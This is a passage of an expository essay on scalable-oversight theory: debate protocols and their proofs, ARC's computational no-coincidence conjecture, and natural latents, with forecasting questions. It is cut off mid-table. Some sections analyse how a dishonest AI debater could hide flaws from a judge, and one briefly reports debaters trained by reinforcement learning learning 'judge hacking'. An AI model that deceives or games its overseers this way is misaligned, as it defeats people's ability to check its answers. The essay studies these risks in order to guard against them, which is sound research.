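Alice's reward in round k is ρ⁻ᵏ · a · (v − p). Here p is Bob's earlier probability, v is the verdict (1 for true, 0 for false), and a is 1, −1 or 0 if Alice called p too low, too high or about right. The rounds count down from d to 0, so the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. At the start, Alice also gets a small reward, 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, if her answer matches a draw from Bob's first probability.

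In the factoring example, Bob gives probability 0 to the claim that N is prime. If Alice divides the possible factors into ten intervals, he says that exactly one contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. He therefore gives probability 0.9 to each claim that an interval contains no factor, and probability 0 to all ten claims being true, which matches his probability that N is prime. Alice can gain only by naming an interval where she can predict the direction of Bob's error, and she can't do that because she knows no more about the factor than he does.

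The protocol also has to reward an honest Alice, which requires her argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the verdict is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε. If a claim depends on five subclaims that all have to be true, ρ is 5, since an error of 1 per cent in each can add up to 5 per cent in the verdict.

Suppose ρ is 4, there are two rounds of splitting, and Bob gives a true claim a probability of only 0.2. His error of 0.8 saves him 0.8/64 = 0.0125 on the initial payment. To stay consistent in the first split, he must be off by at least 0.2 on some subclaim. Alice picks that subclaim, and in the next split he must be off by at least 0.05. The human judge then exposes this error at a stake of 1, so Bob loses at least 0.05. If he instead corrects himself at the first split, the stake is 1/16, so his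 error of 0.8 also loses him 0.05. Both losses exceed the 0.0125 he saved, so he would have done better to be honest.

The two guarantees concern Alice's expected payoff.

- Completeness: if Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly and the argument is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob, however much computing power he has.
- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice and every η > 0, there is a strategy for Bob that holds her average payoff below s/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where s is the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob needs a circuit whose size is of order q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², where n is the length of the question, and the circuit may call Alice's strategy at each gate.

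To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob's strategy by gradual correction. They start with uniform probabilities and look for a test that distinguishes Bob's probabilities from the truth and is computable with slightly more effort than Alice's strategy. Whenever such a test exists, they use it to adjust the probabilities. A standard result about gradient descent limits the number of adjustments. One cannot run this procedure, because each adjustment requires knowing the truth, but it proves that a small enough circuit exists. AISI's open problem about the estimator, mentioned in the opening section, concerns the gap between proving that a circuit exists and having an algorithm one can run.

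The factor 2^(3q) arises because Bob's strategy covers every combination of truth values for the q subclaims. The factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99. The protocol is therefore practical only for arguments that split into very few parts at a time.

### An error in the first proof

In a footnote to the version of 23 July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues disclose an error in the main theorem of their first preprint. The statements above follow the corrected version. In the preprint, Bob gave conditional probabilities, such as the probability of the third subclaim given the provisional truth values of the first two. He had to defend this number if Alice chose the third subclaim for the next round. The corrected version uses the marginal probability instead, which does not depend on the values drawn for the other subclaims.

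For example, suppose Alice has hidden one false subclaim among four, and neither debater knows which it is. Bob reasonably treats all four as equally likely to be false. A quarter of the time, the random draw makes the first three true, and Bob's conditional probability for the fourth is then 0. But the draw reveals nothing about the real subclaims, so the fourth is still true with probability 3/4. Alice can challenge Bob's number as too low and expect a profit without knowing which subclaim is false. If Bob gave marginal probabilities instead, he would only have to defend 3/4.

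The repair changes the theorem as well as the proof. The bound on Bob's circuit grew from a multiple of 2^(2q) to a multiple of 2^(3q). The old stability parameter was below 1, so errors had to shrink between the subclaims and the verdict. The new parameter, ρ, can't be below 1, because Bob can let a decisive group of subclaims fail together with probability ε, which makes the verdict wrong with the same probability.

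The corrected version appeared thirteen months after the first preprint. A forecasting question written in June 2025 about the theorem as printed would therefore have needed a rule for amended statements.

### What the theorem leaves out

In comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes said she was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. The difficulty she had described with Christiano was how to distinguish a liar's long and delicate argument from an honest one that is just as long and delicate. Refusing to trust any such argument can always stop the liar, but it does not distinguish the two. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can defeat both by casting a little doubt on every step.

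Irving agreed with her. Jacob Pfau, another commenter, replied that most people who knew about the problem should change their minds considerably, unless they had already realised that it threatens only completeness. The disagreement seems to be mostly about what people had believed before. The theorem helps if one feared that training by debate would reward liars, but it helps very little if one hoped to use debate on questions whose honest arguments are delicate.

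Barnes also objected that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate. This was true of the 2025 definition. The corrected theorem allows such arguments, but as ρᵈ⁺¹ grows, an honest Alice's guaranteed payoff shrinks, and so does the difference between honesty and lying that training would have to detect.

It is unclear how often honest arguments are stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that, under the 2025 definition, stable arguments exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support each basic claim. But the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent, so somebody has to establish this separately. For example, ten news reports that rely on one press release would look like ten independent pieces of evidence.

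### Choosing what to check by its influence on the verdict

Prover-estimator debate has two further weaknesses. Its soundness guarantee holds only on average over questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on which strategy Alice has adopted. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol that avoids both weaknesses for the same class of stable problems.

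The running example is a claim that counts as true if a majority of published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and each subclaim says that one particular paper is correct and supports the claim. Alice marks every subclaim as true or false. If the claim is false, at most 49 subclaims are true, so if she marks 66 as true, at least 17 of those marks are wrong. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of finding a false subclaim is at least 17/66, or about one in four. If she marks only 50 as true, a single wrong mark is enough to change the verdict, and Bob's chance may be as low as one in 50.

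Fractional block sensitivity extends this calculation to any rule for combining subclaims. A set of subclaims is sensitive if flipping all its truth values changes the verdict. Each subclaim gets a nonnegative weight, chosen so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight. With 66 subclaims marked as true, every sensitive set contains at least 17 of them, so a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough, and the total is 66/17 ≈ 3.9. With 50 marked as true, each needs a weight of 1, and the total is 50. If every subclaim has to be true, as in a mathematical proof, the total is the number of subclaims.

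In the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already shown that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity, at the true answers, is at most ρ. Li and colleagues turn the weights into a strategy for Bob. In each round, Alice splits the current claim and marks the subclaims. She loses at once if the agreed rule doesn't produce the answer she gave, or if the sensitivity exceeds a limit ρ fixed in advance. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and it becomes the claim for the next round. After d rounds, the human judge checks the remaining claim.

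If Alice's answer is wrong, correcting all her wrong marks must change the verdict, because the rule gives the right answer when all the marks are right. Her wrong marks therefore form a sensitive set, so their weights add up to at least 1, while all the weights add up to at most ρ. Bob thus picks a wrong mark with probability at least 1/ρ, even if he doesn't know where the errors are. Alice must then defend a false claim in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the judge catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

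| Papers marked as true, out of 99 | Marks that must be wrong if Alice is lying | ρ | Minimum chance of catching her after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 13% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 1.7% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 0.13% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.0008% |

A debate with three rounds and 99 subclaims per round has 99³ = 970,299 possible final claims. If ρ is 4, one debate catches a liar with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. About 190 independent debates are then enough to catch her with probability 95 per cent, and each needs at most one human judgement. If ρ is 50, that number rises to about 375,000.

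The guarantee holds for each individual question. An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument wins whatever Bob does, and an honest Bob who can repeat the debate often enough almost certainly catches a lie, whatever Alice does. Neither has to anticipate the other's strategy, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable.

Alice cannot choose the sensitivity freely, though. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, an honest Alice has to mark 50 as true, and with ρ set to 4 she loses even though she is right. Her defeat is evidence that her answer is false only if there is reason to think a stable argument exists. Bob's calculation can also be hard. For a majority vote, the weights follow from symmetry, but for an irregular rule with 99 subclaims, Bob could have to consider an astronomical number of sensitive sets.

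In the factoring example, Alice needs every interval to be free of factors, so with ten intervals the sensitivity is 10. If the limit is below 10, she loses immediately. If it is 10 or more, the protocol needs so many repetitions that random search would probably find the factor anyway. Barnes and Christiano made this point in 2020 without quantifying it. The protocol accepts an argument only to the extent that random checking could have exposed a flaw in it.

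### A barrier at ρᵈ

Li and colleagues also prove that, in a certain sense, nobody can do better. They consider an argument that is fully laid out, with a different question to human judgement at the end of each branch and a sensitivity of at least ρ at every split. The judge sees the whole argument, has an honest Bob as an assistant, can talk to Alice as much as he likes, and can choose each query to human judgement based on earlier answers. To be right with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the human answers are, he and Bob still need at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ queries. With ρ = 4, three rounds (d = 3) and an error rate of 5 per cent, they need at least 58 queries.

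The proof hides a flaw where the judge seldom looks. For any strategy with m queries, there is a set of final claims that would reverse the verdict if their truth values changed, but that the strategy examines with probability at most m/ρᵈ. The exponent is d because the sensitivities multiply from round to round. Flipping the answers in that set reverses the correct verdict, but if Alice talks as before, the judge usually sees exactly the same debate.

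The bound counts Bob's predictions of human judgement as well as the questions that people answer. It therefore doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, in which people answer one question but the debaters work through the entire argument.

Li and colleagues ask whether some other protocol could get past the barrier by exploiting the limits of Alice's computing power. Those limits alone will not be enough. Suppose an argument holds only if every one of a huge number of final claims is true. If they all are, an honest Alice says "true" every time. If one randomly chosen claim is made false, a lying Alice can still say "true" every time, which takes no computing power, and the judge is no more likely to notice. Such a protocol must therefore also rest on some assumption that rules out these lies. Barnes suggested looking for a protocol that detects when the debaters understand a subject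 well enough to know which part of an argument would contain a flaw, but nobody has yet turned this into a theorem.

The other possibility is to stop treating human judgement as a black box. Complexity theorists have shown that a single unlimited prover can convince a judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but their method uses the internal workings of the computation. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could apply this method to human judgement, because that would more or less require reading the code that implements a person's judgement. They leave open whether a milder assumption would be enough.

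Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, drop the second debater. They object that debate assumes two AI models of equal ability, one of which is truthful, and they develop proofs in which a single model convinces the judge. According to Li and colleagues, these proofs work in two cases. In the first, the computation must give the same result even if a small fraction of the human answers is wrong. This is a special case of low sensitivity, with the same weight on every subclaim. In the example with 66 of 99 papers, equal weights give a total of 99/17 ≈ 5.8 instead of 3.9, because they also cover the papers that Alice marked as false. In the second case, human judgement must behave like a low-degree polynomial. The lower bound does not apply under this assumption, but there is little reason to think that people's judgements satisfy it.

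The objection about equal ability applies more to prover-estimator debate than to the other newer protocol, by Li and colleagues. In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, Irving wrote that the protocol needs Bob to know what Alice knows, which is plausible if both are copies of the same model. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob only has to understand the structure of Alice's argument, so he can be much weaker than she is.

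### Tests with language models

Experiments have barely tested these questions. Li and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 and 2024, all published before prover-estimator debate was introduced, as some evidence that debate helps certain limited language-model judges check other models' output. Irving said in 2025 that experiments since the original obfuscation post had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem. Barnes wanted experiments with well-trained human judges to test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

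Something similar to debate is already used in training. Li and colleagues mention a large mathematical model for which one system criticised proofs and another criticised the criticisms. According to its title, a July 2026 research update found that reinforcement learning on debate games improved the accuracy of proposals but also led to "judge hacking". Judge hacking differs from obfuscation because a debater who exploits the judge's weaknesses doesn't need an argument with a well-hidden flaw. The theorems assume that human judgement at the final step is correct, so they don't protect against judge hacking.

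### A forecast about the barrier

The lower bound is probably correct. Its proof is only a few pages long and relies mainly on linear programming duality, so a credence of 0.97 seems reasonable even after the error in the 2025 preprint. It is more interesting to forecast whether someone will find a realistic assumption under which debate can do better.

The question has to be worded to exclude two easy but uninteresting ways past the barrier. The judge could run a primality test himself and ignore Alice's intervals, or one could assume that the debaters can always find every flaw, which brings back the situation of the previous section. The wording also has to exclude the algebraic assumption of Chen, Kalai and Xi.

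Theorists have produced a substantially better protocol about every one or two years since 2023, and AI systems now contribute to complexity theory themselves. But those protocols all treated human judgement as a black box, and the next advance needs an assumption that nobody has yet formulated. A probability of about 0.2 seems reasonable for the following question:

By 31 December 2029, will someone publish a proof that a debate protocol decides some family of yes-or-no questions with a polynomial number of steps and queries, although ρᵈ grows faster than every polynomial in the length of the question? Here d is the depth of a decomposition tree and ρ is the smallest fractional block sensitivity at any of its splits, with both terms defined as in the October 2026 version of *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. ρᵈ must grow this fast for every tree that the agreed rule allows for the family's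 true claims. The count includes all steps taken by the judge and the honest debater, and all their queries to human judgement or to heuristics that the debaters share. The judge must be right with probability at least 2/3 on every question, against any dishonest debater limited to polynomial time with access to the same heuristics.

The proof may assume that one-way functions or collision-resistant hash functions exist. It may also restrict human judgement, but not to low-degree polynomials. The published work must show that a polynomial-time judge cannot decide the family alone or with a written proof from one debater. It must also show that a dishonest debater can hide flaws in such trees so that no polynomial-time debater can find them. The question resolves "yes" if the proof appears in a refereed venue, or if two complexity theorists who did not work on it confirm in writing that it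 is correct and meets these conditions. Otherwise, it resolves "no" at the deadline.

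## The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Debate supervises an AI system through the arguments it produces. Another approach is to explain a neural network's behaviour from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but this can work only if such an explanation exists. In the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman states the belief that one exists as a precise conjecture about circuits. ARC researchers had formulated the conjecture in 2023.

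### Gowers's principle

The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked why mathematicians often believe statements that nobody has proved. For example, they believe that π is normal, which means roughly that every digit appears equally often. Gowers points out that there is no apparent reason for any digit of π to appear more often than the others, least of all a reason whose effect doesn't show in the first million digits. Without a reason, such a bias would be an outrageous coincidence. His general principle is that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason.

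The reason does not have to be a proof. For example, primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those that leave remainder 1. Up to 100, there are 13 of the first kind and 11 of the second. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

The principle also differs from ordinary induction. Suppose 11 per cent of the first million digits of π were 3s, which is 33 standard deviations above the expected number. By induction, we would expect the surplus to continue in later digits. Gowers's principle implies only that the surplus has a reason, which may or may not imply that later digits will have a surplus too.

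### The formal statement

In a reversible circuit, every gate permutes the possible values of its bits, so one can always recover the input from the output. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. P(C) is the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, that receives C and an advice string π and meets two conditions:

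- For every C with property P(C), V accepts C with some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

Neyman suggests drawing a random circuit with n² layers. Each layer groups the 3n bits randomly into triples and applies to each triple one of the 8! = 40,320 permutations of its eight possible values.

V may accept some circuits for which P(C) is false. Consider a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. Those 2n bits have 2ⁿ settings that end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. On average there is one such violation, and the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V must accept every circuit of this kind for which P(C) holds, but it may be unable to tell them from the others. So it should accept them all once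 the advice points out the untouched bits. The advice thus provides evidence that P(C) may be true but doesn't prove it.

### How large the coincidence is

There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If C were a random permutation, each of them would have a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that ends in n zeros. One would therefore expect 2ⁿ violations, and the chance of none would be about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

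For n = 5, there are 1,024 such inputs, each with a 1/32 chance of being a violation. The expected number of violations is 32, and the chance of none is about e⁻³², or one in 80 trillion.

That isn't outrageous yet, because there are so many circuits. For n = 5, Neyman's recipe allows more than 2²⁰⁰⁰ of them, so many would satisfy P(C) by luck. For n = 20, there are fewer than 2^240,000 circuits, and the chance of satisfying P(C) is about 2^(−1,500,000), so luck would almost certainly not produce even one that does. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, says this is what "outrageous" is meant to mean. Ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities. If each has a 1 per cent chance of coming true, about ten will do so by luck, and they need no other explanation.

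Some circuits do satisfy P(C). For example, if C flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. The structure of this circuit is obvious, and the conjecture is roughly that every circuit satisfying P(C) has some structure that a short string can describe.

The calculation treats random circuits as random permutations. Gowers showed in the 1990s that random reversible circuits share many statistical properties with random permutations, and he later conjectured that no efficient observer can distinguish sufficiently deep random reversible circuits from random permutations. *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026) describes this conjecture as wide open, since a proof would imply P ≠ NP. A proof would still not establish the figure e^(−2ⁿ), because an efficient observer can't check P(C).

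The 99 per cent condition needs much less. If the outputs for any two inputs are close enough to independent, the number of violations has a mean of 2ⁿ and a variance of about 2ⁿ. Chebyshev's inequality then implies that at most about one circuit in 2ⁿ has no violations.

However, the conjecture fails for n = 1 if read literally. The random circuit is then a single gate on three bits, and P(C) holds if the four inputs that end in 0 all go to the four outputs that end in 1. This is true of one gate in 70, or 1.4 per cent. V must accept all of these, so it can't reject 99 per cent of random circuits. Requiring the second condition only for large n would fix this, but a forecasting question based on the printed text would have a trivial answer.

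### Wordings that make the claim trivial

ARC first tried a simpler setting, counting triangles in a random graph. The graph has three groups of n vertices, and each possible edge between two groups is present with probability of order 1/√n. For n = 10,000 and a probability of exactly 1/√n, the expected number of triangles is about a million, with a standard deviation of about 2,000. A graph with somewhat more than ten million would be an outrageous coincidence. ARC proved that a linear-time verifier, given short advice, can accept every such graph while rejecting almost all random graphs. Two other researchers extended the result to polygons and to the permanent of a matrix. ARC concluded that these settings were not rich enough to be interesting and turned to circuits.

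The first version for circuits used a single output bit, and the coincidence was that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. Neyman gives two reasons for dropping it. First, many natural kinds of random circuit mostly compute a constant, so always getting 1 would not be surprising. Second, if half the outputs of a typical circuit were 0, V could run the circuit on 20 random inputs and accept if every output was 1. This test would need no advice and would wrongly accept about one circuit in a million.

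ARC then considered circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output n zeros. Sampling no longer works, since only about one input in 2ⁿ would reveal a violation. However, random circuits can still collapse to a constant. Reversible circuits avoid this because they map different inputs to different outputs.

The conjecture also depends on which gates the circuits use. A Toffoli gate flips its third bit if the first two are both 1. A commenter on the post noted that a circuit made only of Toffoli gates sends the all-zero input to the all-zero output, so P(C) always fails. A verifier that rejects everything would then satisfy the conjecture.

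### Between NP and coNP

The opposite danger is a claim so strong that hardly anyone would believe it. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has an easily checked certificate, whereas NP requires one for every "yes". Deciding whether P(C) holds is in coNP, since a single violating input proves that it doesn't.

Deciding whether P holds is also among the hardest problems in coNP. Take any circuit D with n input bits and one output bit, and build a reversible circuit on three n-bit blocks, x, y and z, that leaves x and y unchanged and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. An input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so P holds for the new circuit if and only if D never outputs 1. (Neyman's footnote has this the wrong way round, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) Deciding whether a circuit never outputs 1 is as hard as any problem in coNP.

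If V had to reject every circuit for which P(C) fails, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. ARC's researchers, like most complexity theorists, believe that NP ≠ coNP. They hope the conjecture can still be true because V only has to reject 99 per cent of random circuits. This lets V accept any circuit that looks non-random in a way that could produce P(C). For instance, it could count each type of gate and accept if the counts are far from what chance would give. The difficult cases are the circuits that look random in every such respect and still satisfy P(C).

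The connection with NP and coNP makes the conjecture very hard to refute. If NP = coNP, a perfect verifier exists and the conjecture is true, so a disproof would show that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP. A disproof also could not consist of a list of proposed counterexamples with a proof that each satisfies P(C), because V could accept those proofs as advice. It would have to show indirectly that every verifier misses some circuit.

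Neyman thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, so a proof may be out of reach. He expects that nobody can rule out a circuit that satisfies P(C) by luck, however implausible that is. Finding a particular V that probably works still seems realistic to him.

### Reasons for and against

The main argument for the conjecture is Gowers's intuition, applied to circuits. There is also a little experimental evidence. When a commenter asked why a circuit drawn uniformly from those with P(C) should have a short explanation, ARC replied that it had looked at small circuits of this kind and that their structure was obvious at a glance. Small circuits are weak evidence because for small n many circuits should satisfy P(C) by luck, and the simplest ways of satisfying it may also be the most common.

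A sceptic in the post's comments argued that most mathematical truths are arbitrary and have no explanation shorter than checking them. Gödel proved that some statements with short proofs in a strong system have only astronomically long proofs in a weaker one, and any fixed language for heuristic arguments might have similar gaps. Hilton again answers that an arbitrary truth needs no reason unless it was very unlikely beforehand. This answers the examples about individual programs that happen to stop after 100 steps, but it doesn't show that one verifier can cover every kind of structure, as the conjecture requires.

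Neyman reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. He gives no probability of his own, but he believes advice only slightly longer than the circuit would probably be enough. He also thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an uninteresting reason than false for an uninteresting reason. In *refuting NCP*, another researcher describes several failed informal attempts to refute the principle. That researcher still expects it to hold for many compressible systems but not in general. Nobody seems to have published a proof, a counterexample or a conditional refutation.

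### Replacing 99 per cent by a higher figure

The 99 per cent figure is arbitrary, and *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (de Bona, 2025) considers what happens if V has to do better. De Bona starts from a slightly weaker version of the conjecture, in which V must reject 99 per cent of the random circuits for which P(C) is false. He then uses V to check its own mistakes.

A circuit C is a false positive if P(C) fails but V accepts C with some advice. A violating input and the advice together certify this, so recognising false positives is a problem in NP. A polynomial-time translation f therefore turns every false positive into a circuit that violates P, and every other circuit into one that satisfies it. The new verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C), each with suitable advice. Any circuit that satisfies P passes, because its translation also satisfies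 P. A false positive passes only if V also wrongly accepts its translation.

This helps only if V is not wrong about nearly all the translated circuits. De Bona assumes that some choice of f makes V reject at least a fixed fraction δ of the translated circuits that violate P, and he calls this assumption Reduction-Regularity. If δ is one half, each round halves the error rate, and ten rounds reduce it from 1 per cent to about 0.001 per cent.

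If the translation squares the length of the circuit, each round doubles the exponent in the running time, so after ten rounds the exponent is 1,024 times as large. The verifier V still runs in polynomial time for any fixed error rate. But if the running time grew only in proportion to the number of rounds, one could make the error rate smaller than one over the number of circuits. V would then make no mistakes, and NP would equal coNP.

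De Bona finds his assumption quite reasonable but leans towards thinking the conjecture is false. Hilton doesn't see why the assumption should hold, and says that even an unconditional version of the result, with this exponential overhead, would not lower his credence much. The argument does suggest a route to a conditional refutation. If someone showed that efficient amplification is always possible, the conjecture would contradict NP ≠ coNP.

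### A version for neural networks

Neural networks differ from reversible circuits in many ways, and random networks often don't behave like random functions. Each unit of a network applies an activation function to a weighted sum of its inputs. In very wide networks with random weights and suitable settings, the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard normal distribution. Tanh qualifies because its positive and negative values cancel. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, averages about 0.4. After one layer, the signals from two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32, and further layers increase it. Subtracting this average from ReLU removes the problem.

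This result has led to a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and about log n layers of width n. In this version, P(C) means that none of the 2ⁿ inputs of 1s and −1s makes all n outputs negative. The conditions on V stay the same. The researchers who proposed it are agnostic about whether it is true.

The neural network version of the conjecture has an error as worded. The output has 2ⁿ possible sign patterns, as many as there are inputs, so on average one input gives the all-negative pattern. A random function has about a 37 per cent chance of never producing that pattern. P(C) would therefore often hold by chance, and V couldn't accept every network that satisfies it while rejecting 99 per cent of random networks. Halving the number of outputs would fix this by raising the expected number of violations to 2^(n/2). Another difficulty is that the proven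 bound on the dependence between outputs shrinks only polynomially with the width of the network, whereas for reversible circuits the dependence can be exponentially small.

### What ARC wants explanations for

A trained network predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights. ARC regards this as a surprising mathematical fact that must have an explanation in the weights. An algorithm could use the explanation, without anyone needing to understand it, to flag outputs that look good for an unusual reason or to estimate how often the network will do something catastrophic.

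The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the second use. Suppose a catastrophe occurs only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating this by running the network would take about 10¹⁸ trials. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, one can instead estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them, which takes three million trials in total.

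Neyman's post describes ARC's belief in the conjecture as "at least partly load-bearing" for its belief in this agenda, although ARC had not worked on the conjecture directly for some time. In 2025, ARC adopted a more practical target, the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, every network has an explanation, no longer than a constant times the number of weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The algorithm must be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never relies on untested inputs behaving like tested ones. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle can't yet replace the conjecture as a forecasting target. ARC reports an algorithm that is competitive with sampling for wide networks with random weights, but trained networks are much harder.

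### What a disproof would change

Neyman writes that if the conjecture is false, ARC may lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and turn to something else. How far ARC should change course would depend on the disproof. A disproof that exploited the 99 per cent threshold or the choice of gates would call for a better statement of the conjecture, but one showing that surprising behaviour often has no compact cause would damage the idea behind the whole agenda.

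Even then, the result would concern worst-case circuits, and training may never produce anything like them. ARC has a second form of the matching sampling principle, in which an explaining algorithm tracks the training process, takes about as long as training, and has to explain only the networks that training produces. This version could hold even if the conjecture is false.

A proof would be of limited help to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), because it would show that advice exists but not how to find it. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer notes that most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of rewriting a program so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its behaviour. If someone had hidden a network's structure in this way, searching the finished weights for it would be hopeless,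 so ARC wants to watch the training.

Another difficulty, which *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* calls "extremely hard", is deciding how much of a limited computing budget to spend on explaining each part of a network's behaviour. Winer acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in an estimate, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Over the next few years, progress on such examples will probably be better evidence about the agenda than whether the conjecture is proved or disproved.

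### A forecast for the conjecture

A credence of about 0.5 in the repaired conjecture seems reasonable, since both sides rely mostly on intuition. An unconditional resolution is much less likely, because a disproof would settle whether P = NP and a proof may not exist. A conditional refutation is more realistic, and AI systems have recently refuted other conjectures that specialists trusted. If the conjecture is false, the chance that someone will show this by 2030 under standard assumptions may be one in five, which gives a probability of about 0.1 for the following question:

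By 31 December 2030, will someone publish a refutation of the statement below?

*There are a polynomial-time algorithm V and a polynomial p with two properties. For every reversible circuit C on 3n bits that satisfies P(C), V accepts C with some advice string of length at most p(|C|), where |C| is the size of C. For all sufficiently large n, V accepts at most 1 per cent of random circuits with any advice string of that length.*

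*A computational no-coincidence principle* defines P(C) and describes how to draw the random circuits, which have n² layers. The refutation may assume that NP ≠ coNP, that one-way functions or indistinguishability obfuscation exist, or that these random circuits are pseudorandom permutations. It may also assume that the cryptographic objects withstand attacks of exponential length, but nothing further. The question resolves "yes" if the refutation appears in a refereed venue, or if a proof checker accepts it and two complexity theorists who did not work on it confirm that the formal statement matches the one above. It resolves "no" at the deadline, or earlier if a proof of the statement meets the same standard. Later changes by ARC to its conjecture do not affect the question.

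## The natural latents conjecture and its failed and renewed proofs

Even if a network's behaviour always has an explanation in its weights, people can use that explanation only if they understand its variables. An AI system and its overseers might predict the same events equally well and still divide the world into different concepts. The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell study when one agent can express its concepts in another's terms. In April 2025 they offered a prize for proving a conjecture about this. They announced their own proof that August, but an error found in October invalidated it. Lorell published a different, computer-checked proof in August 2026.

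### Two agents and a bent coin

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents with learned models of the same environment. The agents give the same probabilities to everything they can observe but explain their observations with different latent variables, which neither observes directly. For example, Alice and Bob both see two batches of 1,000 tosses of a bent coin. Alice's latent is the coin's bias, the probability of heads, while Bob's are its shape and weight. The paper also assumes that the agents agree on how to split the observations into parts, here the two batches X₁ and X₂.

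A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, X₁ contains no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone reveals as much about Λ as both parts together, and so does X₂ alone.

These conditions make translation possible. Suppose Alice can determine her latent exactly from either batch, and Bob's latent is any variable that mediates between the batches. Given Bob's latent, the batches are independent. Alice's latent is a function of each batch alone, so given Bob's latent it must be independent of itself, which means it is constant. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell show that, without further assumptions, no more general conditions guarantee such a translation.

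### The stochastic and the deterministic definition

In practice the conditions hold only approximately, so the definitions need a measure of error. The entropy H(A | B) is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about A when B is known. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information I(A; B | C) is how much learning B reduces the uncertainty about A when C is already known.

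Λ is a stochastic natural latent to within ε if

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε,  I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε  and  I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε.

It is a deterministic natural latent to within ε if

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε,  H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε  and  H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε.

In the terminology of *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, each part then approximately determines Λ. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one with the same ε, but a stochastic one need not be deterministic. If Alice attaches a random number to a stochastic natural latent, the result is still a stochastic natural latent but not a deterministic one, because neither batch contains any information about the number.

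Noise also interferes with translation, since Bob can't know Alice's random number. When they announced *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell complained that an earlier paper based on stochastic latents had needed an "ugly and confusing caveat on everything". With the deterministic definition, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most the sum of her two redundancy errors and his mediation error.

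The coin's bias illustrates the difference. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the mediation error is zero. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, the second batch adds about half a bit of information about the bias to what the first revealed, so the two stochastic redundancy errors are about 0.5 bits each. But 1,000 tosses reveal only the first few binary digits of the bias and practically nothing about the hundredth, so H(Λ | X₁) is infinite. Alice can make it finite by dividing the range of possible biases into equal intervals and recording only which interval contains the bias.

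| Number of intervals | Mediation error (bits) | Each deterministic redundancy error (bits) | Sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.88 | 0 | 3.9 |
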